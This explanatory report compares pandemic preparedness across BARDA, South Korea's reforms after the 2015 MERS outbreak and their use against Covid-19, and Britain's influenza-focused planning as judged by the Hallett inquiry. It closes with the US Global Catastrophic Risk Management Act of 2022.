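People outside government would also notice if BARDA disappeared. Companies depend on its contracts, announce each award to their investors, and have factories in the states and districts of members of Congress. By contrast, Friedrichs told CNN that his office had worked "very much behind the scenes". That may be a sensible way to coordinate departments, but it left few people outside government with a reason to defend the office.

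Party politics may explain part of the difference. Biden created the pandemic office, which took over his Covid-19 team, while BARDA was established under George W. Bush and helped deliver the Covid-19 vaccines during Trump's first term. There are too few cases to separate the effect of party politics from the effects of money and contracts.

Under Kennedy, BARDA kept its anthrax contracts, which Americans have treated as a matter of national defence since 2001, but lost the mRNA programme that might have been most useful in an influenza pandemic. The law and the budget kept the agency open but let the health secretary decide which vaccines it would pay for.

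## South Korea after the MERS outbreak of 2015

An outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) killed 38 people in South Korea in 2015 and led the country to rebuild its defences against infectious disease. MERS, a coronavirus disease first reported in Saudi Arabia in 2012, is often fatal but spreads poorly outside hospitals, and the Korean outbreak was under control within about two months. Less than five years later, Korea had to use its reforms against COVID-19, a severe pandemic, whereas the pandemics that Ford and Bush had prepared for did not come or came in a milder form.

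### One traveller, five spreaders

A 68-year-old businessman returned to Korea from the Middle East on May 4, 2015, fell ill a week later and went from hospital to hospital for treatment. By the time a laboratory confirmed on May 20 that he had MERS, he had exposed many other patients. The Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (2015) reported 26 infections traced to one hospital where he had stayed, in *Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Outbreak in the Republic of Korea, 2015*.

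Investigators then traced his contacts too narrowly and missed a man who had been on the same floor but in a different room. That man travelled to Seoul and spent May 27 to 29 in the crowded emergency room of Samsung Medical Center, one of the country's leading hospitals, where he infected 85 people. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022) attributes 153 of the 186 cases to five patients, including these two men.

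In late July, *2015 MERS outbreak in Korea* (Ki, 2015) found that all but three of the confirmed infections had probably occurred in hospitals. According to official figures in *Worry experienced during the 2015 Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS) pandemic*, the cases were 82 patients, 65 relatives or visitors and 39 hospital workers. Many relatives were infected partly because Korean families often nurse patients at the bedside. The government quarantined 16,752 people.

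### The hospitals nobody would name

For 18 days after the first diagnosis, the government refused to name the affected hospitals. People who had visited one couldn't know that they should report a fever, and others couldn't tell which hospitals to avoid. On June 4 the mayor of Seoul, an opposition politician, announced that an infected doctor had attended a meeting of about 1,500 people. Three days later the health ministry named 24 hospitals.

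*Effect of Information Disclosure Policy on Control of Infectious Disease*, a study of daily case counts, found that new cases fell significantly after the disclosure. The timing makes it hard to say how much the disclosure contributed. Most people infected in the Samsung emergency room at the end of May would have fallen ill in early June, so new cases were likely to drop soon afterwards anyway.

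It was also unclear who was in charge. Mijeong Park's *Infectious disease-related laws* (2017) recounts that leadership passed from the disease control agency to the health ministry, then to the public safety ministry and finally to the president's office. Between June 4 and June 9, the government created three more task forces. MERS was not on the statutory list of infectious diseases when the first patients fell ill.

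The outbreak hurt President Park Geun-hye politically. Her approval rating in Gallup Korea's weekly poll fell from 40% in late May to 29% in mid-June. She postponed a visit to Washington, and in August she replaced her health minister. The country lost about $2.6 billion in tourism revenue, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

In July the National Assembly set up a special committee, which held nine hearings and questioned the directors of the affected hospitals. In August the Assembly passed a resolution calling for reform and asked the national auditors to investigate. The auditors found that officials had started the first investigation late and ended it without considering whether the virus had spread further inside the hospital.

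### What the government changed

The government first put one body in charge. In January 2016 it raised the head of the disease control agency, then called the KCDC, to the rank of vice-minister. The agency gained a 24-hour emergency operations centre, and its director became chair of the national committee on infectious disease. The law also provided for 30 full-time outbreak investigators at the ministry and two in each provincial government. In 2015 most investigators had been young doctors doing their military service.

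A second reform dealt with slow diagnosis. Officials had at first relied on government laboratories to confirm cases, while undiagnosed patients went on infecting others. On July 1, 2015, with the outbreak barely contained, the Korean Academy of Science and Technology convened medical specialists, who recommended copying the American system of emergency use authorization. Congress created that system after the anthrax letters of 2001 to let a regulator allow the use of a medical product before normal approval. Korea adopted the idea only for diagnostic tests, by adding two clauses to its rules on medical devices. At the disease agency's request, the drug regulator can exempt a test kit from the usual review. According to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*, this cuts the wait from several months to as little as one or two weeks. Regulators first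 used the power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika tests.

Investigators in 2015 had depended heavily on what patients remembered and were willing to tell them, and they missed contacts such as a man on the other side of an infected patient's ward. To improve contact tracing, the National Assembly revised the law to let health authorities obtain phone location data and card payment records during an outbreak. Police could take people who refused screening or isolation to a medical facility. To make compliance easier, the Assembly also provided for paid leave and help with living expenses during quarantine.

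The Assembly responded to the secrecy over hospitals by adding Article 34-2 to the Infectious Disease Control and Prevention Act. It requires the health minister to promptly publish patients' movements, the transport they used, the medical facilities they visited and what is known about their contacts. This duty became one of the best-known and most disputed parts of the Korean system.

The last group of reforms concerned hospitals, where the virus had spread in crowded emergency rooms and shared wards. Rules issued in 2017 required general hospitals with at least 300 beds to install isolation rooms with negative pressure, which keeps contaminated air from flowing out. They also limited rooms in new wards to four beds at most hospitals. Because hospitals lose money when they treat infectious patients or close a ward, the government set up a committee to compensate them.

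The new system was tested on a small scale in September 2018, when another traveller brought MERS into the country. Doctors diagnosed him within a day, according to WHO's *MERS shows vulnerability is universal*, and he infected nobody else.

### Testing in early 2020

Korea confirmed its first case of Covid-19 on January 20, 2020. A week later, with only four cases confirmed, health officials called in about 20 diagnostics companies and promised rapid approval for a working test. They authorised the first kit on February 4. American regulators authorised their first Covid-19 test on the same day, but it was a kit made by the CDC for public laboratories, many of which could not get it to work.

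By March 15, 2020, Korea had approved four commercial COVID-19 test kits. According to *Evaluation of Four Commercial Kits for SARS-CoV-2 Real-Time Reverse-Transcription Polymerase Chain Reaction*, Korean laboratories had tested 369,530 people by March 28 and found 9,645 cases, or about one in every 38 people tested. *Lessons from South Korea Regarding the Early Stage of the COVID-19 Outbreak* reports that 581 hospitals and clinics offered tests by March 20. According to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, Korea could test more than 20,000 people a day. Approving the kits so quickly carried a risk, because regulators did not wait for clinical validation.

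Kim compares the emergency systems of the United States and South Korea and argues that each reflected the crisis that produced it. The United States designed its system to distribute drugs and vaccines after a biological attack. It worked badly for tests in February 2020 but well for vaccines that December. South Korea's system could not be used for new vaccines. This legal limit and slow purchasing both contributed to the delay in vaccination, which began only in late February 2021.

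The Assembly kept adding to the system during the pandemic. On February 26, 2020, it amended three health laws, and over the following months it raised the number of national investigators from 30 to 100 and gave local governments power to request location data. On September 12 the KCDC left the health ministry's control and became the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency (KDCA), with its own budget and power over appointments. An early draft of the reorganisation would have moved the agency's research institute to the ministry. Scientists objected publicly, and President Moon Jae-in ordered officials to rewrite the draft.

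### How much credit the reforms deserve

South Korea recorded about 900 Covid-19 deaths in 2020 among 52 million people, roughly a sixtieth of the American rate. The reforms probably helped, but several other things did too. Koreans already wore masks against air pollution and the dust that blows in each spring. The country's only land border, with North Korea, is closed, so nearly all travellers pass through airports and seaports, where officials can screen them.

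The first large cluster was also unusually easy to trace. It began in a Daegu branch of the Shincheonji Church and accounted for just over half of all cases by the end of March. Health officials obtained the church's membership lists and could test members systematically. Tracing the same number of infections would have been much harder if they had started among commuters in Seoul. But the lists would have been of little use without enough tests and investigators to follow them up.

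Japan tested far fewer people than South Korea in the spring of 2020 and still had a low death rate that year, which makes it hard to give testing most of the credit.

Taiwan had a similar experience with SARS, another coronavirus disease, which infected 346 people there in 2003 and killed 37, by the WHO's count. Much of the spread was in hospitals, and the authorities sealed one in Taipei with more than 1,000 people inside. The government then strengthened its quarantine law and built a national health command centre. On December 31, 2019, it began checking passengers on flights from Wuhan, and it had recorded only seven Covid-19 deaths by the end of 2020. It relied more on border controls and quarantine than on mass testing. Taiwan's record supports the idea that a frightening hospital outbreak can lead to useful reform. But Taiwan, like South Korea, also had the advantages of masks and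 geography, so the effect of reform can't be separated from theirs.

Privacy is the most serious objection to the Korean approach. Local governments published patients' movements in such detail that neighbours and internet users could sometimes identify them. The National Human Rights Commission warned in March 2020 that officials were revealing more than necessary. In May, during an outbreak linked to nightclubs in Seoul, phone companies gave the authorities the details of more than 10,000 people who had been nearby. Some of the clubs had mainly gay customers, many of whom feared exposure to their families or employers, so the city introduced anonymous testing to encourage them to come forward. Later amendments limited disclosure to necessary information, required officials to remove it once it had served its purpose, and gave patients a way to appeal.

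*COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) describes the final framework as a balance between public health and privacy. Its catalogue of legal changes is useful, but the experts who compiled it had helped make those laws, and the study did not measure how well they worked.

Some of the MERS reforms were also unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Mijeong Park pointed out in 2017 that the law gave the minister, provincial governors and local mayors the same power to order tests and hospital treatment without specifying whose decision took precedence. The government had promised specialised regional hospitals for infectious disease in its post-MERS plan, but by 2020 it had designated only one, which had not opened. In Daegu, more than 1,500 patients were waiting at home for a hospital bed at the beginning of March, and some died before they got one.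 Officials then turned dormitories and training centres into treatment centres for people with mild symptoms.

### Why the changes lasted

South Korea had warnings before MERS. After SARS, which barely touched the country, the government founded the KCDC in 2004. The agency opened a division for public health crises in 2007, and the Assembly rewrote the infectious disease law in December 2009, during that year's influenza pandemic. In 2015 Korea had an agency, a national plan and a modern statute, but all three failed publicly within a few weeks.

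This failure gave reformers a stronger case than a forecast could have, because hearings and audits linked specific mistakes to specific infections. MERS was thus a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and a detailed one. The government could afford to fix most of the mistakes. Some remedies already existed abroad, including emergency authorisation and the American training programme on which South Korea modelled its full-time investigators.

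Kim adds that the outbreak mobilised epidemiologists, who then held posts inside the system and had reasons to defend it. BARDA's contracts similarly gave companies a stake in the agency's survival. But Kim compares only the two countries that already had emergency authorisation laws before Covid-19, so the comparison cannot show how often an outbreak leads to no policy change.

In Canada, creating a public health agency after one outbreak was evidently not enough to prepare the country for the next. SARS killed 44 people there in 2003, mostly in Toronto, and spread largely through hospitals, as MERS later did in Korea. The government founded a national public health agency the next year, but in 2021 Canada's auditor general found that the agency had not been adequately prepared for Covid-19. Korea had less time to forget, with under five years between its outbreaks compared with Canada's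 seventeen, and it used its new powers in 2016 and 2018. But Taiwan also went seventeen years between outbreaks and was ready, so the short interval cannot fully explain Korea's readiness.

Party politics helped South Korea's reforms last. A conservative government introduced them under pressure from the opposition, which won the presidency in 2017 after the Constitutional Court removed Park Geun-hye from office over an unrelated scandal. The new ruling party had itself demanded a stronger disease agency in 2015, so it had no reason to dismantle one just because its rivals had created it.

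### The agency in 2026

The KDCA is still an independent agency, and its first commissioner, Jeong Eun-kyeong, has been health minister since July 2025. The current commissioner, Lim Seung-kwan, presented a new pandemic plan on January 19, 2026. Lim warned that planning only from past experience would probably go wrong, according to KBS World's *Cơ quan phòng dịch Hàn Quốc kiện toàn hệ thống đối phó*. The plan separates diseases such as MERS, which are deadly but spread little, from those such as Covid-19, which spread widely. For the second group, the agency wants to understand a new disease within 100 days, have a vaccine within 200 and vaccinate the population within 300. It also intends to finish developing a Korean mRNA vaccine by 2028, which would reduce the dependence on foreign suppliers that the 2015 reforms did not address.

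Hospital care remains the least settled part of the system. In June the agency described which hospitals would treat patients at each stage of a pandemic (신, 2026, *질병청, 감염병 의료대응체계 새판 짠다…유형·시기별 의료기관 맞춤 '가동'*).

The agency is also still working on faster diagnosis. According to *질병청, '5대 증후군 동시 검사법' 구축…9월 백신 품질관리 방안 발표* (신, 2026), it said in July that by December it would be able to test for five syndromes at once: respiratory illness, haemorrhagic fever, rash, diarrhoea and neurological illness. After criticism of its handling of Covid-19 vaccines, it also promised a plan by September for better vaccine quality control.

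## Britain's pandemic planning before and after Covid-19

Unlike South Korea, which rebuilt its defences after an outbreak exposed their weaknesses, Britain recognised the danger of a pandemic without a disaster to prompt it. From 2005, government assessments consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency the country might face. Yet by June 2023 Britain had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19, and a public inquiry led by Heather Hallett, a retired appeal judge, concluded that the planning had failed the public. Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) is the fullest account of how a government can recognise a risk and still prepare poorly for it.

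### How the government ranked its risks

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit in the Cabinet Office, compiled the rankings in a classified National Risk Assessment, using judgements from other departments. The assessment covered the next five years and gave national and local planners a common list of risks. From 2008 the Secretariat also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register.

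For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario, a severe but plausible version of the event that departments should plan for. They score the scenario for likelihood and impact and plot the scores on a grid. Pandemic influenza had the highest impact score in the first public register and stayed near the top in later editions.

The grid helps officials compare floods with power cuts, but it is much less useful for comparing the largest disasters. In the 2023 edition, any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the top score for deaths, so an accident that killed 2,000 would score the same on that measure as a pandemic that killed several hundred thousand.

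When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first-day briefing gave a pandemic a 3% chance of occurring each year and estimated 750,000 deaths in the reasonable worst case. Officials had derived the 3% from the three influenza pandemics of the twentieth century. That rate implies a chance of about 14% over five years. They reached the death figure by assuming that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die. The 750,000 is more than three times the 228,000 British deaths that Hallett gives for the influenza of 1918 to 1920, although the population had grown by only about half.

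Planners had already imagined a far higher death toll than Covid-19 caused, but they were wrong about the type of disease. The register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza, and the 2017 edition suggested that an outbreak of a new disease might kill up to 100 people. This fitted recent British experience, since SARS had infected four people in the country and killed none, while MERS had infected five and killed three.

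Each risk also had a lead department, which for pandemics was the Department of Health. It could plan for hospitals, but it did not run schools, borders or the welfare system. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own health services, but they largely copied the UK assessment, so its judgement about influenza shaped the plans of all four governments. Scotland published its only edition in 2018, replacing the UK population figures with Scottish ones. Northern Ireland did not update its assessment between 2013 and January 2020, and Wales had no national register.

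### A plan for influenza

The Department of Health published the UK's influenza pandemic strategy in 2011, two years after the mild swine flu pandemic. The department expected a new influenza virus to spread too fast to stop, so it concentrated on coping with the consequences, through stocks of antiviral drugs, advance contracts for vaccine, extra hospital capacity and arrangements for handling many deaths. It saw little use in restricting travel, because modelling suggested that stopping 90% of flights would delay the peak by only a week or two.

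This was defensible for influenza, which takes about three days to pass from one person to the next and so leaves contact tracers almost no time. David Sencer had made a similar argument against a vaccine stockpile in 1976. Covid-19 took about five days in early 2020, and SARS and MERS took longer. Tracing therefore had a better chance against these diseases, though people without symptoms could also spread Covid-19.

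Planners had nothing comparable ready for a slower disease. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, Hallett found that nobody had rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns. Planners also had not considered a new disease that reached pandemic scale and required contact tracing as the first response.

### Alice, Cygnus and Brexit

The government rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak once, in February 2016, a few months after South Korea's MERS outbreak. In Exercise Alice, held by Public Health England, officials discussed how they would handle MERS. They asked for a briefing on what had happened in South Korea and for a plan for choosing between quarantining contacts and asking them to monitor themselves. The outbreak had led South Korea to change its laws, but little changed in Britain, which had no comparable failure of its own for legislators and auditors to investigate.

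Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger. Over three days, about 950 people from government departments, the health service and local agencies acted out the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The exercise report, dated July 13, 2017 in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's evidence list, concluded that Britain's plans and capacity could not meet the demands of such a pandemic. Local officials doubted that social care could take the patients hospitals planned to discharge to free up beds. In the spring of 2020, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, many without a Covid-19 test.

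Exercise Cygnus had shown that Britain was not ready even for an influenza pandemic, and officials had known this for more than two years when Covid-19 arrived. This complicates Hallett's best-known finding, that Britain "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

Theresa May's government created a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 to improve the plans. By June 2020, officials had completed eight of the 22 recommendations from Exercise Cygnus. As part of the follow-up work, government lawyers had drafted an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic. Ministers adapted it into the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020.

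The board did not meet for about a year from November 2018, while departments prepared for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, later found that the Civil Contingencies Secretariat had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work. The staff could not finish the pandemic plans at the same time. The ministers Michael Gove and Oliver Dowden defended the decision before the Inquiry, arguing that it had given officials practice in managing a crisis. It probably did, and knowledge of medicine supplies gained in 2019 was useful in 2020. Brexit explains some of the delay after Cygnus, but not the focus on influenza, which was already in place in 2011.

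### Why nobody challenged the plan

Boris Johnson announced the Inquiry in May 2021. It can compel people to produce documents and give evidence under oath, unlike the expert commissions that Sweden, Norway and Australia chose. For the first investigation, Hallett's team obtained more than 200 witness statements and heard 68 witnesses.

Hallett blamed the failure partly on groupthink, meaning that officials, scientists and ministers shared an assumption and stopped questioning it. Advisers answered the questions officials put to them. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, saw too narrow a range of options and challenged too little of what they were told. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK government's poor pandemic response* quotes her calling this a "systemic flaw". She mainly blamed the leaders of the responsible organisations.

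She was also critical of the method of assessing risk. NHS Providers (2024), which represents English health service trusts, lists five faults that she identified:

- Officials relied too heavily on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.
- They planned to deal with the effects of a disease more than to prevent its spread.
- They gave too little thought to how one emergency could set off others.
- They underestimated long-term risks and the effects on vulnerable people.
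- They failed to connect the assessment of risk closely enough with the strategy for dealing with it.

The second fault follows partly from the scenario. A reasonable worst case describes how many people would fall ill and die, so planners naturally ask how to treat the sick and bury the dead, and are less likely to ask how to reduce those numbers. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports a related problem from early 2020. Mark Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the government had been too concerned with how likely the worst case was and had been slow to act.

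Former ministers gave their accounts in June 2023, a year before Hallett published her conclusions. David Cameron, prime minister from 2010 to 2016, said his government had spent too much time on influenza and too little on other kinds of pandemic. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary during Cygnus, admitted he had shared the groupthink and said Britain should have paid more attention to how East Asian countries dealt with SARS and MERS. Hancock apologised and called the whole doctrine wrong because it focused more on the consequences of a disaster than on how to stop one.

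Cameron and his finance minister, George Osborne, conceded less on public spending. They argued that their spending cuts had repaired the public finances and allowed the government to borrow heavily in 2020. Trade unions and doctors' representatives replied that the same cuts had weakened hospitals and local public health teams. Hallett found that health and social care were running close to or beyond capacity before the pandemic, but she left decisions about spending to elected politicians. Both arguments may be partly right, since a government needs to be able to borrow in an emergency and also needs hospitals with spare beds.

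The failure looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Jimmy Whitworth and Charlotte Hammer, the Inquiry's expert witnesses on disease surveillance, thought it unreasonable to expect full preparation for an epidemic of this size from an unknown pathogen, and Hallett agreed. But Whitworth also called a coronavirus pandemic a "reasonable bet" before 2020, and three of the four large outbreaks Hallett counts in the years before Covid-19 involved coronaviruses. Planners could have prepared to test for a new virus even though they could not have known which one would emerge.

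Groupthink is also an easy diagnosis after a failure, because any group that turns out to be wrong must have agreed on something. Baumgartner and Jones offer a more specific explanation. A small community of specialists ran pandemic planning with little outside attention. Its work was well regarded, since many people in Britain and abroad thought the country was among the best prepared in the world, as an international ranking suggested. Hancock's briefing described influenza as the government's highest risk and almost immediately added the reassurance that contingency plans existed. Influenza's high place on the risk register may therefore have reassured ministers as much as it worried them.

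### What Britain built in the emergency

The Vaccine Taskforce was the most successful new body. Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, proposed it in April 2020, and Johnson chose Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist who invested in drug companies, to lead it and report directly to him. The taskforce ordered seven vaccines of four different types before anyone knew which would work, so that the programme could succeed even if several of them failed. It also helped pay for trials and manufacturing. On December 8, 2020, Britain became the first country to give the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine outside a trial.

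In *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, Hallett calls vaccines and treatments "two of the success stories of the pandemic". Earlier preparation contributed to the success of the vaccines. Scientists at Oxford University had used British public money to develop a MERS vaccine and could adapt the same technology to the new coronavirus. Kingdon's point about ready solutions applies here too. In January 2020, Britain had a usable design for a coronavirus vaccine but none for a national testing system.

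Ministers applied the taskforce's model to AI in 2023. By then they had divided the taskforce's work between other bodies and sold a publicly funded vaccine manufacturing centre in Oxfordshire, which the buyer never brought into use. These decisions underlie a complaint by Nichola Brook, a solicitor for more than 7,000 bereaved families, in IBTimes UK's *Why the UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before*. She said that Britain was less able to make vaccines in April 2026 than at the start of the pandemic. This claim needs qualifying because Moderna now makes mRNA vaccines in Oxfordshire under a ten-year partnership with the government, and Britain had no such factory in 2020. Her complaint is stronger if the next disease needs another kind of vaccine, since Britain depends heavily on one company and one technology.

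The government also replaced its public health agency during the pandemic. In August 2020 Hancock announced that he would abolish Public Health England, and the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) took over its work on infectious disease in October 2021, along with the national testing and tracing service. UKHSA is England's third such agency since 2003; the first lasted ten years and the second eight and a half. South Korea instead kept the agency that had failed in 2015 and gave it more staff and powers. Reorganisation can bring scattered functions together, as UKHSA did with testing and disease surveillance, but each change takes up managers' time and breaks working relationships with local health teams.

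### New strategies and partial acceptance

Since 2023, governments of both main parties have written plans that focus less on influenza. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. It covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and in it the government said it was already investing about £1.5 billion a year. Two months later, a new National Risk Register replaced "pandemic influenza" with "pandemic". In March 2025, the UK Health Security Agency listed 24 families of viruses and bacteria as research priorities.

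Posner's test gives a rough idea of whether £1.5 billion a year is enough. The 2023 register's worst case is up to 840,000 deaths. At £2 million each, a common official value in Britain, that would be a loss of about £1.7 trillion. Dividing £1.5 billion by that loss gives an implied probability of roughly 1 in 1,100 a year. The register's estimate is 5% to 25% over five years, or between 1% and 6% a year, which is ten to sixty times higher. This suggests underspending, but as Parson pointed out about asteroids, such a ratio cannot show how many deaths the next billion pounds would prevent.

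Hallett made ten recommendations in July 2024, two weeks after Labour came to power. In the statement published as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she called for an independent statutory body as her most important proposal. It would consult outside experts and voluntary groups and give governments strategic advice on preparing for emergencies that affect the whole country. Keir Starmer, the new prime minister, said he was "personally committed" to learning the lessons, according to The Independent's *Starmer says ministers will ‘carefully consider’ Covid inquiry recommendations*.

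In its January 2025 response, the UK government (2025) admitted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. It broadly agreed with the recommendations but did not agree to create the body (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*). It also kept lead departments, which Hallett wanted to abolish for emergencies of this kind, and gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role.

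One reasonable objection to the statutory body is that ministers would still decide how much to spend. It would also add another organisation to a structure so complicated that lawyers at the hearings called the charts of it "spaghetti diagrams", and the American pandemic office shows that a statute cannot guarantee staff or influence. But a body outside government could publish an unwelcome finding quickly, whereas the government kept the Cygnus report from the public until October 2020, after the pandemic had begun.

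The UK government (2025) also promised to monitor whether it was meeting its commitments, and published an update later that year. The Scottish Government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry* (2026) shows how quickly such a routine can slip. In early 2025 Scottish ministers planned to hold an oversight meeting on pandemics every six months. In early 2026 they received a written update instead of a meeting, and by July they had no date for the next one.

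### Pegasus and the strategy of 2026

The British government held its largest pandemic exercise, Exercise Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. According to Business News Wales' *£1bn Invested in Health Protection as New Pandemic Strategy Published*, every government department, the devolved governments and local emergency planners took part as a simulated pathogen spread over several weeks. Exercise Cygnus had started with the simulated pandemic already well under way, so Pegasus gave participants more chance to practise detecting and containing a disease before it became widespread.

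On March 25, 2026, the health department published a Pandemic Preparedness Strategy that drew on the early findings. It replaced the 2011 influenza strategy, which had remained Britain's official pandemic strategy for six years after the government, according to Hallett, "virtually abandoned" it on its first encounter with Covid-19.

The new strategy comes with about £1 billion for health protection, including vaccines, surveillance and the ability to test the whole population. Ministers also plan to draft an "All Pandemic Hazards Bill" and keep it ready for Parliament. Their predecessors did much the same after Cygnus, but the new bill would cover several types of pathogen. On the same day, the UK government responded to the Inquiry's second report, on political decisions during the pandemic, and promised to record its progress on 19 recommendations on a public dashboard.

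The government published two more responses in the autumn. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), published on September 14, deals with ten recommendations about healthcare. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), Hallett had found that the health systems "came close to collapse". One of her proposals, reproduced by Patient Safety Learning, is that governments publish plans for extra emergency care, including the number and type of staff needed, and review them every three years. The department's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026), published on October 16, covers five recommendations on vaccines and treatments.

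These responses are policy statements that can commit a department to act, but hospitals need trained staff and spare beds before they can take more patients. In a YouGov survey of 1,006 health service workers reported by IBTimes UK, 69% were not confident that Britain could deal with another pandemic, and none thought the service very well prepared. Staff opinion is an imperfect measure of readiness, but these workers would have to carry out the plans.

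Starmer, who made the personal commitment, is also no longer prime minister. Andy Burnham had been in office for about 100 days by late October 2026, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. He is from the same party as Starmer, so the change is a mild test of whether the programme can survive new leadership. Each new Inquiry report puts some pressure on the government, because it brings publicity and requires a response. That pressure will weaken after the final report, which is due no later than summer 2027, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*.

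### Promised, funded and working

By late 2026, the main parts of the programme had reached different stages.

| Capability | Promised | Funded | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | Better access to vaccines and treatments | Yes, within the £1 billion | Moderna produces vaccines in Oxfordshire |
| Protective equipment | More products and sizes in the stockpile | Purchases continue | A stockpile exists |
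| Mass testing and tracing | UKHSA services that can expand in an emergency | Yes, within the £1 billion | UKHSA has still to complete the new services |
| Emergency powers | A bill to keep in reserve | Drafting costs little | No new act is in force |

Testing is the most revealing of these, because Britain has built a mass testing system before. Hallett's seventh report, published on November 19, 2026, describes what happened before that system existed. British scientists had an effective test by mid-January 2020, but laboratories could not process enough samples, and in March officials stopped community testing and tracing. The government was "effectively blind" to the spread of the virus, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. Officials did not know what private and public laboratories could do, whereas South Korea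 had called in its diagnostics companies when it had four confirmed cases. British officials also failed to work with local authorities experienced in contact tracing.

Hallett also rejected the old view of border restrictions. About 6.8 million people arrived by air in February 2020 and 3.8 million in March, and she thought that having all of them self-isolate for 14 days could have had a significant impact. Modellers in 2011 had been right that travel limits mostly buy time, but a few weeks would have been more useful in 2020 than they had assumed for influenza, provided that the government used the time to expand testing.

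She compared Britain with Singapore, Australia and Germany, which were better prepared to test and trace and had much lower death rates in the first six months. Those countries also differed from Britain in geography, the timing of their first outbreaks and hospital capacity, so testing alone cannot account for their lower death rates.

Hallett judged that the British system was "extremely effective" once it was running. In March 2021, however, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had found no clear evidence that the service had made a measurable difference to the course of the pandemic, despite a budget of £37 billion over two years. The two judgements may be partly compatible. The laboratories eventually processed very large numbers of tests, but a test only slows an epidemic if the infected person stays at home, and many people could not afford to. The system could also be too burdensome.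 In one week, about 4.5 million people were self-isolating, and businesses ran short of staff.

Most of the large laboratories built for Covid-19 have since closed. The biggest, the Rosalind Franklin Laboratory in Leamington Spa, opened in 2021 and stopped testing in January 2023, and the government later put the building up for sale. There were reasons to close it, since most people had been vaccinated, free mass testing had ended, and a laboratory of that size is expensive to run with few samples to process. But the closures also removed trained teams and working supply chains. Three years later, the government promised to build new services for large-scale testing.

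UKHSA could avoid repeating this by paying hospital, university and commercial laboratories to hold spare machines and chemicals and to practise switching to a new disease, rather than by keeping a giant laboratory idle. This would be closer to South Korea's use of private companies. The 2026 strategy includes larger stocks of testing chemicals and equipment, but the laboratories would also need money for staff and regular practice in years without an outbreak, when ministers are under most pressure to spend it on patients already waiting for treatment.

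## Laws for catastrophic risk as a whole

Bush, South Korea and Britain all planned for one kind of disaster, but the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which the US Congress passed in December 2022, covers several. It requires the federal government to assess pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and dangerous new technologies together, and to plan for the aftermath. Two researchers in New Zealand have proposed a permanent office with a similar purpose, and a Canadian government unit has looked into where the idea came from.

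### A law inside a defence bill

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2022. They led their parties on the Senate's homeland security committee, which approved it by voice vote six weeks later. One more senator from each party then joined as a sponsor.

In its accompanying report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs justifies the bill with two documents, one from a private foundation that studies global risks and one from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range forecasts for the US government. No single disaster prompted the bill, and the justification lists pandemics among the dangers without mentioning Covid-19, then in its third year.

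The full Senate never voted on the bill by itself, and LegiScan's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) records that it "died in chamber". But in October, senators offered its text as part of a homeland security package to attach to the defence bill (Congressional Record, 2022). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members use it to carry measures that would not get floor time of their own. This measure became law with the defence bill on December 23.

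The act lost some of its force on the way. The committee's version would have created an interagency committee within 90 days, with a representative of the president as co-chair. It would also have required a report on whether the government's plans to keep itself running could cope with such disasters. The final text has neither. The secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) coordinate the work instead, and the U.S. Code gives the secretary no new authority except to do so. A bill that FAS's *Global Risk* supports would set up an interagency taskforce of the kind that the final text lacks. (FAS is the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group.)

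Passing a law this way requires little attention from leaders, which helps when voters seldom raise the subject. It also leaves few people committed to the law afterwards. Portman, the law's main Republican sponsor, retired from the Senate in January 2023.

### What the act orders

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It limits existential risk to outcomes that "would result in human extinction", so a permanent loss of humanity's prospects does not count. Congress may have been wise to exclude such a loss, since officials would struggle to recognise it, let alone plan for it.

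The first duty is to produce an assessment within a year and then every ten years. It must estimate the combined risk over the next 30 years, giving likelihood and consequences separately. It must also give these estimates for each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over the next decade.

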